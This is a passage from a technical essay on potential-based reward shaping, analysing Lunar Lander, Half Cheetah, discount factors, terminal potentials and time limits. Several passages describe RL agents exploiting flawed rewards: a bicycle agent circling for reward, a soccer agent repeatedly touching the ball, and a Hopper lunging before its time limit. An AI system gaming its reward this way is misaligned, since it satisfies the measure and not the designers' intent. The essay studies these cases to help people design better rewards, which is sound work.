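Half Cheetah has no separate goal either. It is a running task that uses MuJoCo, another physics engine. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, the reward is a forward term minus a control cost, where the forward term is a weight times the displacement during the step, divided by the time the step takes. This looks like a reward for speed at each moment, but speed multiplied by time is distance. In an older edition of the page, the Farama Foundation gives a step length of 0.05 seconds, and the default weight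 is 1, so each metre forward earns 20 points. The forward rewards of an episode add up to

20 · (x_T − x_0)

which is a boundary term with the potential 20x. An episode only ever ends through truncation, as the Farama Foundation also documents, after 1,000 steps or 50 simulated seconds. A robot that averages 5 metres per second earns 5 points a step and 5,000 points in all, whether it runs at a steady pace or in bursts.

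The sum is exact because the code measures displacement. The blog post *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) reproduces the source of a related MuJoCo task, which records the horizontal position before and after the simulation step and divides the difference by the elapsed time. If the code used the robot's instantaneous speed from the physics engine instead, the rewards would add up to the distance only approximately.

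The same source also adds a fixed "healthy" reward at each step while the robot stays in an acceptable posture, as does the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, another MuJoCo task. A robot that stands still keeps collecting this reward, so the reward is not a potential difference. Lunar Lander's leg bonus would work the same way under the mistaken reading.

We can therefore tell shaping from the task by asking what an agent should do if the end potential were zero. In Half Cheetah, this would mean subtracting all the forward reward at the end, up to a constant that depends on the starting position, so only the control cost would distinguish one policy from another.

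| Task | Terms paid as differences | Best policy with the end potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | distance, speed, tilt, leg contact | come to rest without crashing, using little fuel |
| Bipedal Walker | forward progress, body angle | avoid falling, using the motors as little as possible |
| Half Cheetah | forward progress | leave the motors off |

Forward progress is the task in both walking benchmarks, and the body-angle term in Bipedal Walker is guidance. In Lunar Lander, all four difference terms can serve as guidance because the ±100 already makes landing the task. The distance term is also the only part of the reward that depends on the pad's location. Simmons and colleagues wanted their agents to aim between the flags, as human players do, so they reduced the +100 for landings outside them, which made the base reward depend on the pad's location too.

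## The missing discount factor

The agent's discount factor appears nowhere in the Lunar Lander code. The theorem asks for γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the code pays Φ(s') − Φ(s), and most people train their agents with γ a little below 1. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s') shows what the difference amounts to:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping and does not change the optimal policies, provided the potential is zero at the end of the episode. The remainder, (1 − γ)Φ(s'), is an additional reward that can change them. At every step the agent receives a small fraction of the potential of the state it has just reached, so it earns more by spending time in high-potential states.

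At the starting height, where Φ = −141, the remainder is −1.41 per step for γ = 0.99 and −0.141 for γ = 0.999. Firing the main engine subtracts 0.30 per step for fuel. The remainder is therefore nearly five times the size of the fuel penalty with γ = 0.99, and about half its size with γ = 0.999. Leaning by 0.4 radians subtracts another 0.4 per step at γ = 0.99, which is also more than the fuel penalty.

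A hovering lander's potential is constant, so its shaping reward is 0 and the −1.41 never appears in its rewards. The loss comes from delay. The lander can still collect 141 points on the way to Φ = 0, and each step of waiting reduces their present value by 1%, or 1.41 points. Exact shaping would offset that loss with a reward of 1.41 for the step. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) derives the same split by starting from exact shaping and separating it into progress, Φ(s') − Φ(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s'). Lunar Lander's shaping reward includes only the progress term.

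Omitting the discount factor can change the optimal policy. In the three-state task with γ = 0.9, if dropping to a hard landing is worth 8.5 points instead of 4, descending and landing gently is still optimal, at 9 points. With potentials of −20, −10 and 0 for High, Low and Down, exact shaping adds 20 to both returns. The undiscounted difference adds 20 to dropping but only 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 to descending, so dropping becomes optimal, with a return of 28.5 against 28. Descending gets 1 point less than under exact shaping because omitting γ changes the shaping reward for the step into Low by 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

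### An average of the potentials along the way

Over a whole flight, each intermediate potential Φ(s_k) enters the discounted sum twice. The agent gains it on arrival, with weight γ^(k−1), and loses it on departure, with weight γ^k. With exact shaping the two weights are equal and the potential cancels. Here (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) of it survives, and the shaping rewards of the first n steps add up to

−Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ)·Σ_{k=1}^{n−1} γ^(k−1) Φ(s_k) + γ^(n−1) Φ(s_n)

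The weights on Φ(s_1) to Φ(s_n) add up to 1, because those inside the sum add up to 1 − γ^(n−1) and the weight on Φ(s_n) is γ^(n−1). The total is therefore a weighted average of the potentials along the path, minus the potential at the start.

An agent cannot earn an unlimited discounted return from the undiscounted difference, even by looping. The return is a weighted average of the later potentials minus the starting potential, and an average can't exceed its largest term. No state in Lunar Lander has a potential above +20, so a lander that starts at a potential of −141 can collect at most 161 points of discounted shaping reward. In the three-state task, going up and down forever earns 10, −10, 10, −10 and so on, which comes to about 5.3 with γ = 0.9. This equals the weighted average of the two potentials, about −14.7, plus 20.

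The guarantee requires a total that doesn't depend on the path, but the average does, to a degree set by γ. In a flight of 300 steps, the final potential carries 74% of the weight if γ = 0.999 and only 5% if γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, half the weight falls on the first 69 steps, which is less than a second and a half of flight.

In the formula, adding a constant to Φ in every state changes nothing, because the average rises by as much as −Φ(s_0) falls. The figure of −1.41 per step therefore depends on where the potential is set to zero. It is correct when the potential is zero at the end of an episode, as the theorem requires.

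### Two steady descents

Suppose a lander goes from Φ = −141 at the top of the screen to Φ = +20 on the pad, and its potential rises by the same amount at each of n steps. Every step then pays 161/n, and the discounted sum is

(161/n) · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

| Shaping reward, discounted | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Descent in 100 steps | 102 | 153 |
| Descent in 300 steps | 51 | 139 |
| Exact shaping with zero potential at the end, either descent | 141 | 141 |

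With γ = 0.99, the fast descent earns twice as much as the slow one, and with γ = 0.999 it earns 14 points more. Timing within a flight also matters. At γ = 0.99, a lander that waits at the top for 200 steps and then descends in 100 earns only about 14 points of shaping reward, while the steady 300-step descent earns 51.

No real lander gains potential this evenly, because it has to pick up speed first and Φ penalizes speed. To check whether this penalty favours a gentle descent, we can compare two flights that start and end at rest, using the forces in the code and average thrust. In the fast flight, the lander falls freely for 45 steps and then brakes at full power for 60, which is about the fastest descent possible. In the slow flight, it falls at 2 lengths per second until just above the pad and takes about 247 steps.

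The free fall lowers the potential by nearly 60 points before braking starts to restore it. The fast flight still earns more shaping reward than the slower one, about 56 points against 30 for γ = 0.99 and about 147 against 135 for γ = 0.999. The advantage is smaller than in the idealized case, but the shaping reward favors a quick descent despite the penalty on speed.

### Where the undiscounted difference is right

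If γ = 1, the remainder is zero and the code's difference is exactly the theorem's shaping reward. People also score the task without discounting, since the 200-point threshold refers to the undiscounted sum. The code's rewards are therefore correct for scoring, but they don't match the theorem's shaping reward when an agent discounts them.

Adding γ to the code would reverse the problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that when the potential is negative, the undiscounted sum of exact shaping rewards grows with the length of the episode. If Lunar Lander used exact shaping for γ = 0.99, with zero potential at the end, the steady 100-step descent would add about 201 points to the score and the 300-step descent about 322. An agent could then raise its score by descending more slowly. The developers also can't know which γ users will choose, and the undiscounted difference at least scores everyone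 the same way.

The undiscounted difference is also right for some tasks that never end. The sum of rewards in these tasks may grow without limit, so one can compare policies by their *average reward* instead of discounting. This is the limit, as T goes to infinity, of the total reward over the first T steps divided by T. The undiscounted differences over those steps add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If Φ is bounded, this sum divided by T goes to zero, so the shaping doesn't change any policy's average reward.

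Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, use shaping in this setting to construct rewards that have the same near-optimal policies but differ in how informative they are to a learner. They define the cost of a step as the largest possible reward minus the reward received. For each pair of states, they find the lowest expected total cost of getting from one to the other, and they measure a task's difficulty by the highest of these values. In a large class of tasks, shaping can raise or lower this measure by at most a factor of two. Their analysis assumes finitely many states and rewards within a fixed range, and they warn that a potential chosen without knowledge of the task may push rewards outside that range.

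The argument requires both a bounded potential and an endless task. Half Cheetah's potential of 20x is unbounded, so its average shaping reward per step doesn't vanish but equals the robot's forward speed, which the task is meant to reward. Lunar Lander's potential is bounded in any ordinary flight, but its episodes end. One could make the task endless by starting a new flight after every landing, but the jump from the pad back to the top of the screen would then have to subtract about 161 points. Plangym's copy of the code clears the stored potential at each reset, so the jump subtracts nothing. Each descent would therefore add another 161 points, which averages 1.61 per step for landings that take 100 steps and 0.54 for landings that take 300. The reward would again favor faster landings, even without discounting.

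### The discount factors people use

Stable-Baselines3 is a widely used library of learning algorithms, and its companion, the RL Zoo, supplies settings for common tasks. The published settings for Lunar Lander use different values of γ. Stable-Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2* uses 0.999, and its *A2C Agent playing LunarLander-v3* uses 0.995. Its *SAC Agent playing LunarLanderContinuous-v2* and its A2C agent for the continuous version both use 0.99. The user theicfire trained a DQN agent through the RL Zoo with 0.99, the default for DQN in the Stable-Baselines3 documentation.

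| Algorithm | Throttle | γ | Remainder per step at Φ = −141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | on or off | 0.999 | −0.14 |
| A2C | on or off | 0.995 | −0.71 |
| A2C | continuous | 0.99 | −1.41 |
| SAC | continuous | 0.99 | −1.41 |
| DQN | on or off | 0.99 | −1.41 |

PPO and DQN agents trained on "the Lunar Lander reward" therefore face tasks in which the extra reward differs by a factor of ten. The published scores don't show whether this affects the landings. The SAC agent, with γ = 0.99, averages about 252 points, and the A2C agent, with γ = 0.995, averages about 32, with a standard deviation of 139. But the two agents also differ in algorithm, task version and training length, which was 500,000 steps for SAC and 200,000 for A2C. A fair test would use one algorithm with a fixed γ and change only the form of the shaping reward.

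### What exact shaping gets wrong on a single step

One advantage of the undiscounted difference over the exact form is that it always has the right sign, positive when the potential rises and negative when it falls. Grzes and Kudenko (2009), in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, identified the discount factor, the type of reward and the way the potential is evaluated as influences on how well shaping works. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restate the part of that analysis about γ. When a potential varies continuously, exact shaping gives some small changes the wrong sign. If Φ is positive, it penalizes an improvement smaller than ((1 − γ)/γ)·Φ(s). If Φ is negative, it rewards a drop smaller than ((1 − γ)/γ)·|Φ(s)|.

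Lunar Lander's potential is negative nearly everywhere in flight. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = −141, exact shaping would reward any drop in potential of less than about 1.4 points. A lander climbing past the starting height at a steady 4 lengths per second is going the wrong way and loses 1.2 points of potential per step. Because of its speed, its potential is about −194, so exact shaping would give it +0.75 for the step, while the code subtracts the full 1.2.

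These wrong signs don't affect which policy is optimal, because later rewards make up for them. They can mislead an agent early in training, so the form in the code is arguably better for early learning. With γ = 0.999, exact shaping rewards only drops in potential of less than about 0.14 points, which is small compared with the changes in most steps of a real flight.

### Is the preference for speed a fault?

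The base reward already favours quick landings, since the total fuel penalty grows with time in the air and discounting makes an early +100 worth more than a late one. A designer might well have deliberately added an extra penalty for being far from the pad, moving fast or leaning over. The important questions are how strong that penalty is and what an agent would give up to land sooner.

We can quantify that with the two flights from rest to rest, by calculating how often the fast one could crash and still have as high an average return as the slow one. Suppose the slow flight always lands safely, while the fast one sometimes crashes at touchdown, where it gets −100 instead of +100 and misses the 20 points for its legs. The figures below are rough because they assume average thrust and apply the ±100 at the moment of touchdown.

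| γ | Fuel and ±100 only | With the code's shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 46% | 75% |
| 0.999 | 18% | 22% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |

By the official score, an agent should accept at most about a one-in-nine chance of crashing to save the extra 142 steps. An agent with γ = 0.999 would accept a somewhat higher chance, mostly because it discounts the base reward, so the missing factor does little harm there. With γ = 0.99, discounting alone makes the agent too willing to risk a crash, judged by the score, and the missing factor makes it much more willing. Real agents don't face exactly this choice, since a well-trained one can usually descend quickly without crashing. The comparison is more relevant to the early and middle stages of training, or to windy versions of the task, where descending quickly does risk a crash.

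The preference is reasonable, but its size is arbitrary because it depends on 1 − γ, and people often choose γ to make training work rather than to describe the task. For example, the release notes of RL Baselines3 Zoo record that the maintainers lowered γ for two algorithms on Swimmer, another simulated-robot task, to get more consistent results. In Lunar Lander, lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.99 for the same reason would also multiply the penalty for time in the air by ten. With exact shaping, γ would still have some influence, as the middle column shows, but the guidance wouldn't add to it.

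A designer who wants fast landings could instead subtract a fixed amount at every step. This would also change the task. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes can end. But the designer would have chosen the amount, and changing γ would not affect it.

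## How the end of an episode breaks the guarantee

On every step except the last, the Lunar Lander code with γ = 1 gives exactly the shaping reward the theorem requires. Potentials cancel because the agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses it on the next step. The final state has no next step, so its potential stays in the total reward. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this leftover potential can change the optimal policy.

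### The potential that nothing takes back

Let U be the return of an episode under the base reward. Exact shaping adds the boundary term to it, so the shaped return is

U + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The agent's actions determine where the episode ends, and therefore Φ(s_T).

In Grześ's example, the agent stands in a state with potential 0 and can step to either of two goals. Both end the episode.

| Goal | Base reward | Potential | Shaped reward |
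|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0 | 1000 | 1000γ |
| g2 | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should choose g2. With shaping, g1 gives a higher return when 1000γ exceeds 100 + 10γ, which happens when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Nearly everyone uses a larger γ. At γ = 0.99, the return is 990 for g1 and about 110 for g2. The potentials in the example are extreme, but smaller ones can also make the agent prefer the wrong goal when the base rewards are closer together.

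This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, which in its discounted form covers tasks that never end. In that setting, a finished episode stays in its final state forever, and each step spent in a state with potential Φ adds a reward of γΦ − Φ. With γ = 0.9, the agent would receive 900 for entering g1 and then −100 on each later step. Those penalties have a discounted total of −900, which cancels the 900 and leaves g1 with no advantage. If the simulator stops at the goal, the agent receives the 900 but none of the penalties.

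Grześ solves this by setting Φ(s_T) = 0, whatever state the episode ends in. Entering g1 then gives a reward of 0 and entering g2 gives 100. If another episode passes through the same state and continues, the state keeps its usual potential in that episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses the same rule for tasks whose episodes vary in length, setting the potential to zero at whichever step is last.

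When γ = 1 and every policy eventually reaches an end state, the potentials of the end states only have to be equal. Grześ proves this by treating the task as one unit of flow from the start to the end states. If every end state has potential C, every policy collects C exactly once. With discounting, the value of C does matter. A positive C would reward the agent for finishing early, however the episode ends, because γ^T C is larger for shorter episodes.

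### Why dropping the last shaping reward fails

Grześ proposed giving no shaping reward on the step into a goal in his doctoral thesis, and he explains in the 2017 paper why this doesn't work. It does fix the example above, where the step into the goal is the only step. But suppose each route has one more state, with potential 1000 on the way to g1 and 10 on the way to g2. The base rewards still come at the goals.

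| Rule for the final step | Return via g1 | Return via g2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no shaping reward | 1000γ | 10γ + 100γ = 110γ |
| Set the goal's potential to zero | 1000γ − 1000γ = 0 | 10γ + γ(100 − 10) = 100γ |

If the designer drops the final shaping reward, reaching the wrong goal gives the higher return for every γ above zero. The potential term left over in the return only moves back by one state, from γ^T Φ(s_T) to γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)). Setting the goal's potential to zero works because the last step then subtracts the potential of the state before it, which cancels the leftover term.

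The slides for Grześ's conference talk also list a condition from the 1999 paper that steps *out of* a goal give no shaping reward. This is easy to satisfy because an episode has no steps after the goal, but it doesn't limit the shaping reward the agent gets for reaching the goal. Bahrpeyma notes that the requirement of zero potential at the end of an episode was added after the original theorem.

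### What the final step of Lunar Lander leaves in the score

The Lunar Lander code does what Grześ's thesis suggested, because the ±100 replaces the shaping reward on the step that terminates an episode. For the potentials to cancel with γ = 1, it would have to pay −Φ(s_(T−1)) as well. Because it doesn't, Φ(s_(T−1)) stays in the return, and the agent in effect receives

±100 + Φ(s_(T−1))

for ending the episode.

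This strongly affects where the lander should land. The table compares two landings in which the lander starts at rest at the top of the screen, uses 30 points of fuel, and comes to rest upright on both legs. One is at the centre of the pad, and the other is at x = 0.5, well outside the flags, on level ground at the same height as the pad.

| | Centre of the pad | x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at rest | +20 | −30 |
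| Shaping, from a starting potential of −141 | +161 | +111 |
| Coming to rest | +100 | +100 |
| Fuel | −30 | −30 |
| **Return** | **231** | **181** |
| Return if the end potential were zero | 211 | 211 |

The 50-point gap comes entirely from the distance term in Φ, the only part of the reward in *lunar_lander.py* that depends on the pad's location.

If a designer made the shaping fully policy-invariant, the agent would no longer have any direct reason to aim for the pad. Most people would describe the task as landing between the flags, but only the shaping rewards this. Its distance term guides the agent during the flight, and it becomes part of the goal only because the final step doesn't cancel it.

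An agent trained with invariant shaping might still prefer the middle of the screen, because the pad is flat and the agent is less likely to tip over there. Between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, for example, the ground can slope by nearly 30 degrees, and the agent can't observe the slope before it lands. But it would have no reason to prefer the centre of the flat stretch to its edge, or to fly back to the pad from other ground that was just as safe. Under the present reward, an agent at x = 0.5 should accept a loss of up to 50 points to fly back, which equals the fuel penalty for nearly six seconds of hovering.

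Discounting weakens this incentive. If the missing γ were added but the final reward were still replaced, a 300-step flight would leave a leftover of γ^299 Φ(s_299). The 50 points would then be worth about 37 with γ = 0.999 and 2.5 with γ = 0.99. The code's undiscounted difference gives an agent with γ = 0.99 more reason to head for the pad, because it also rewards high potentials along the way. Correcting only the discount factor could therefore remove most of the pad's value without guaranteeing that the optimal policy stays unchanged.

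### How the leftover ranks crashes and loops

The same leftover separates one crash from another. A lander that falls freely from the top of the screen hits the ground at about 13.7 lengths per second, with a speed penalty of 183 points. Another lander brakes and hits the pad with its body at 3 lengths per second, for a penalty of 40. Ignoring fuel and any contact with the legs, the returns are:

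- free fall: 141 − 183 − 100 = −142
- slow crash: 141 − 40 − 100 = +1

If the end potential were zero, both episodes would return 41 before the fuel penalty, and the free fall would rank higher because it burns no fuel. For an agent that can't land yet, the leftover potential provides useful information that the base reward lacks.

It can also make a successful landing score lower than a crash. A lander that turns one full circle loses 628 points for tilt, and if it lands without turning back, it never regains them. Even a perfect landing at the centre of the pad would score about −397, far less than the slow crash. As in Grześ's two-goal example, the better outcome scores lower because it ends at a lower potential. This probably doesn't change the optimal policy in Lunar Lander, since a lander can avoid the full turn and score better than both, but it does change the order of the policies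 below the optimum.

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, argue that designers may want to keep a non-zero final potential to speed up learning. In a task that rewards only reaching a goal, if the potential is zero wherever an episode stops, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. A non-zero final potential gives near misses a different return from episodes that end far from the goal.

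Their method uses two learners to get this benefit without making the final policy worse. One learner chooses the actions and trains on the shaped reward, including the leftover potential. The other trains on the same experience with the original reward, and the method returns its policy. They prove that this second policy converges to the original optimum, provided the learning algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose. A single agent trained on Lunar Lander also benefits from the leftover potential, but there is no second learner to remove the resulting bias.

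Setting the final potential to zero also means that the step into any end state adds −Φ(s) to the reward, which is positive when Φ(s) is negative, even if the ending is bad. In *Reward Machines* (2020), for example, an agent has to fetch coffee without breaking decorations, and shaping gives it 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking one, depending on whether it already has the coffee. The total over the episode is still correct, because this reward only returns what the agent had lost or would otherwise have gained later. A designer can't correct the single step by giving bad endings a lower potential, because unequal end potentials break the guarantee.

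### When the clock ends the episode

If the 1,000-step limit ends the episode, the agent gets the ordinary reward for the last step rather than +100 or −100. The leftover potential is then the potential of the final state.

Gymnasium's two flags for the end of an episode, `terminated` and `truncated`, matter for *bootstrapping*, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain. An agent that bootstraps uses its own estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards it hasn't seen yet. After an ordinary step, the agent moves its estimate for the old state towards the target

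r + γV(s')

where r is the reward and V(s') is the estimated value of the new state. If the step terminated the episode, no more rewards can follow, so the target is r alone. If the step only hit the time limit, the flight could have continued, and the agent should still include γV(s').

Many users overlooked this difference while Gym still had a single "done" signal. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled it correctly. Agents written from the other three would learn that no future reward follows a state reached at the time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for learners that reuse old experience.

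Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that whether an agent should bootstrap at the limit depends on what it is supposed to optimize. The limit may be part of the task, so that rewards after it don't count, or it may only be a training convenience that gives the agent fresh starting states.

If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump once for +1 and then lose a point on every remaining step. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time remaining can't learn this, because the first and last steps look identical to it, so its best policy is never to jump. Pardo and colleagues also gave the time remaining to an agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It learned to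 throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance and would have made it fall only after the episode had ended.

That would be a bad policy if the robot were meant to keep hopping. For such tasks, the researchers let the agent bootstrap at the time limit. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, their Hopper agent could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Towers and colleagues make the same point with a racing car. If the race terminates at the finish line, a car that would crash just beyond it loses nothing, but if the episode is only truncated there, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

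### Two rules for the potential at the limit

Researchers treat the potential at a time limit in two ways, each correct for one of the two objectives. Grześ sets it to zero wherever an episode stops, explicitly including episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero only at true endings, and at the time limit they keep the usual potential and bootstrap.

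If rewards after the limit don't count, the shaped return contains the leftover γ^T Φ(s_T), and setting the potential to zero removes it. If they do count, the agent adds an estimate of them. In the shaped task, the correct estimate is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), where V is the value under the base reward. The rewards and the estimate then add up to

[U + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)] + γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = U + γ^T V(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

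The final potential cancels because the estimate includes the later steps that would have taken it back. Combining the wrong rule with the wrong objective leaves an error:

| | Agent doesn't bootstrap at the limit | Agent bootstraps at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Potential set to zero | no error | −γ^T Φ(s_T) |
| Potential kept | +γ^T Φ(s_T) | no error |

With a negative potential such as Lunar Lander's, setting the potential to zero when time runs out and also bootstrapping would reward the agent for being far from the pad at that point. Keeping the potential but not bootstrapping would reward it for being close.

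How much these errors matter depends on γ. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the leftover term as a bias from cutting an infinite task short, and the bias shrinks as the step limit grows. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's episodes last at most 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so the final potential has a weight of about 0.04 by then. After Lunar Lander's 1,000 steps, the weight is negligible at γ = 0.99 (about 0.00004) but 0.37 at γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.999, the second error in the table would amount to 48 points between hovering at the top of the screen (Φ = −141) and hovering just above the pad (Φ = −10).

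Lunar Lander keeps the potential at the time limit and leaves the time step out of the observation. Both choices suit an agent that bootstraps. Applying Grześ's rule at the limit would require further changes, because the reward on the thousandth step would suddenly include −Φ(s_999), which the agent couldn't predict. For users who want the limit to be part of the task, Gymnasium provides a wrapper that adds the time step to the observation. The official score counts only the rewards from steps that happened, so an agent that bootstraps trains for a slightly different objective from the one used to judge it. The two objectives agree for a lander that comes down within a few seconds.

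### Hovering until time runs out

They differ for a lander that stays in the air. An agent that has learned to avoid crashing but can't yet land reliably may hover instead, so it is useful to calculate how much hovering lowers its return.

A hovering lander fires its main engine on about 57% of the steps, so it loses about 172 points to the fuel penalty over 1,000 steps. This loss hardly depends on how high the lander hovers or how it got there, as long as it ends with little vertical speed.

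The undiscounted scores for a lander that starts at rest are then roughly:

| What the lander does | Shaping | Fuel | ±100 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands at the centre of the pad | +161 | −30 | +100 | 231 |
| Crashes on the pad at 3 lengths per second | +101 | −30 | −100 | −29 |
| Hovers at y = 0.1 above the pad until the limit | +131 | −172 | none | −41 |
| Hovers at the top of the screen until the limit | 0 | −172 | none | −172 |

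Hovering just above the pad for 20 seconds therefore gets a slightly lower official score than a slow crash. If Φ were zero at the time limit, both hovering landers would score −31, even though one of them had almost reached the pad.

An agent that discounts future rewards may choose differently. Suppose it is hovering near the pad and can either try to land now or keep hovering. For simplicity, assume that the attempt takes no time, that it earns +100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails, and that the shaping rewards are too small to matter. The table gives the discounted fuel penalty for hovering and the chance of success above which the agent should try to land.

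| Future that the agent counts | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more steps, then nothing | 11 points, 45% | 16 points, 42% |
| 1,000 more steps, then nothing | 17 points, 41% | 109 points, any chance |
| No limit, as with correct bootstrapping | 17 points, 41% | 172 points, any chance |

With γ = 0.99, the agent gives little weight to fuel it will burn more than a few hundred steps from now. The time limit therefore has little effect, and hovering has a higher expected return than a landing attempt with a 40% chance of success. With γ = 0.999 and correct bootstrapping, hovering forever has a lower return than a certain crash, so the agent should try to land whatever its chances. If the same agent treats the time limit as a true ending and only 100 steps remain, it should hover until the limit unless its chance of landing is at least 42%.

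But the agent can't tell how many steps remain. Pardo and colleagues point out that such an agent receives conflicting targets for what looks like the same state, some that include future reward and some that don't, and learns roughly their average. In Lunar Lander, this average would make the agent underestimate how much reward it loses by hovering. The mistake also reinforces itself, because an agent that hovers more reaches the limit more often and collects more of the misleading targets. Pardo and colleagues found a related problem in a grid task where the agent relearned from a store of past experience. Performance fell quickly as the store grew, but when the agent bootstrapped at the limit, the size of the store had almost no effect.

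A lander can also run out of time on the ground. It earns the +100 only when Box2D puts it to sleep, and firing a side engine can nudge it enough to keep it awake. Suppose it reaches the centre of the pad after three and a half seconds and stands there for the remaining 825 steps, more than 16 seconds, firing a side engine on each step. It keeps the 161 points of shaping, loses 30 for the descent and about 25 for the side engine, and finishes with 106.

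The opposite case is a lander that hovers for most of the episode and touches down on the pad at step 990, too late for Box2D to put it to sleep. It loses about 170 points for fuel, so it scores −9. An agent that treats the time limit as the end of the task learns from this episode that standing on the pad earns no further reward. With bootstrapping, the agent adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed, which should be close to the missing 100 points if it has seen enough completed landings.

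## What happens when a bonus is not a potential difference

Lunar Lander's shaping reward comes close to the theorem's form, except that it lacks a factor of γ and handles the last step of an episode differently. A bonus that lacks the form altogether can do much more damage. The best-known case dates from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen's slides quote, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

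Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at the end. There is no discounting, each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough scores higher than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

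In their 1999 paper on policy invariance, Ng and colleagues mention a similar failure in simulated soccer. Possession matters in soccer, so the designers rewarded their agent for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this kind to rewards that are not potential differences.

### Three small changes to the Lunar Lander reward

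Small edits to the Lunar Lander code would produce the same kind of behaviour. The figures below are rough and assume average thrust, a lander that starts at rest at the top of the screen, and γ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

Suppose the code paid Φ(s') itself at every step, and not the change in Φ. This is an easy mistake to make, since Φ already expresses how promising a state is. A lander with Φ = −50 would then lose 50 points a step, while a crash still costs 100 points once. Two more steps in the air cost as much as crashing, and three cost more. Over whole flights, the totals are:

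| Flight | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Free fall into the ground | 68 | −12,500 |
| Fastest safe landing | 105 | −13,200 |
| Gentle landing at 2 lengths per second | 247 | −23,500 |
| Fastest safe landing, then awake on the pad until the limit | 1,000 | +4,600 |

The landings in the second and third rows leave out the short time the lander needs to settle, which is worth 20 points a step. Free fall has a higher return than both because the ±100 is tiny compared with what the lander loses on the way down. The last row has the highest return because Φ is positive when the lander stands near the centre of the pad, so it gains 20 points for every step it stays awake there. But an agent has to land before discovering this. An untrained agent would get almost only negative potentials and would learn to end the episode as soon as possible.

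Using Φ itself as the bonus also makes its zero point matter. Adding 200 to Φ in every state doesn't change the differences that the current code uses, but it would add 200 points to every step under the altered reward. Hovering at the top of the screen until the step limit would then earn about 59,000 points, compared with about 7,800 for the fastest safe landing, so the reward would favor hovering over landing or crashing.

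A different mistake would be to give 10 points for each leg on the ground at every step, which is one way to misread the official list of rewards. A lander standing on both legs would earn 20 points a step. Five such steps would earn as much as coming to rest, which gives 100 points once and ends the episode. A lander that fired a side engine to avoid coming to rest on the pad for 825 steps, as in the earlier example, would earn 16,500 points and lose only about 25 for fuel.

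Discounting wouldn't prevent this. Standing on both legs forever is worth 20/(1 − γ), which is 2,000 points with γ = 0.99 and drops to 100 only when γ is 0.8. The pad would also lose most of its importance, because landing at x = 0.5 scores 50 points less than landing at the centre, and the lander makes up for that in two and a half steps of standing. It should land wherever it can get both legs on the ground soonest.

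The code could also give 10 points whenever a leg touches down and never take them back. The lander could earn points by bouncing, much like the agent with the soccer ball. If it fires the main engine for 10 steps, it rises about a quarter of a length and lands roughly 29 steps after it started. It gains 20 points for the two legs and loses 3 for fuel. In 825 steps it could bounce 28 times, for about 480 points after fuel, or skip the last few bounces and come to rest for the usual +100.

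Here the discount factor does matter, because every bounce delays the +100. Ignoring fuel, a bounce of n steps is worthwhile if

γⁿ · (100 + 20) > 100

With γ = 0.99, a bounce is worth making only if it lasts fewer than about 18 steps, so the agent should not make the 29-step bounce. With γ = 0.999, the limit is about 180 steps. The same bonus could therefore change the best policy for an agent with γ = 0.999 but not for one with γ = 0.99.

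### Paying for gains and ignoring losses

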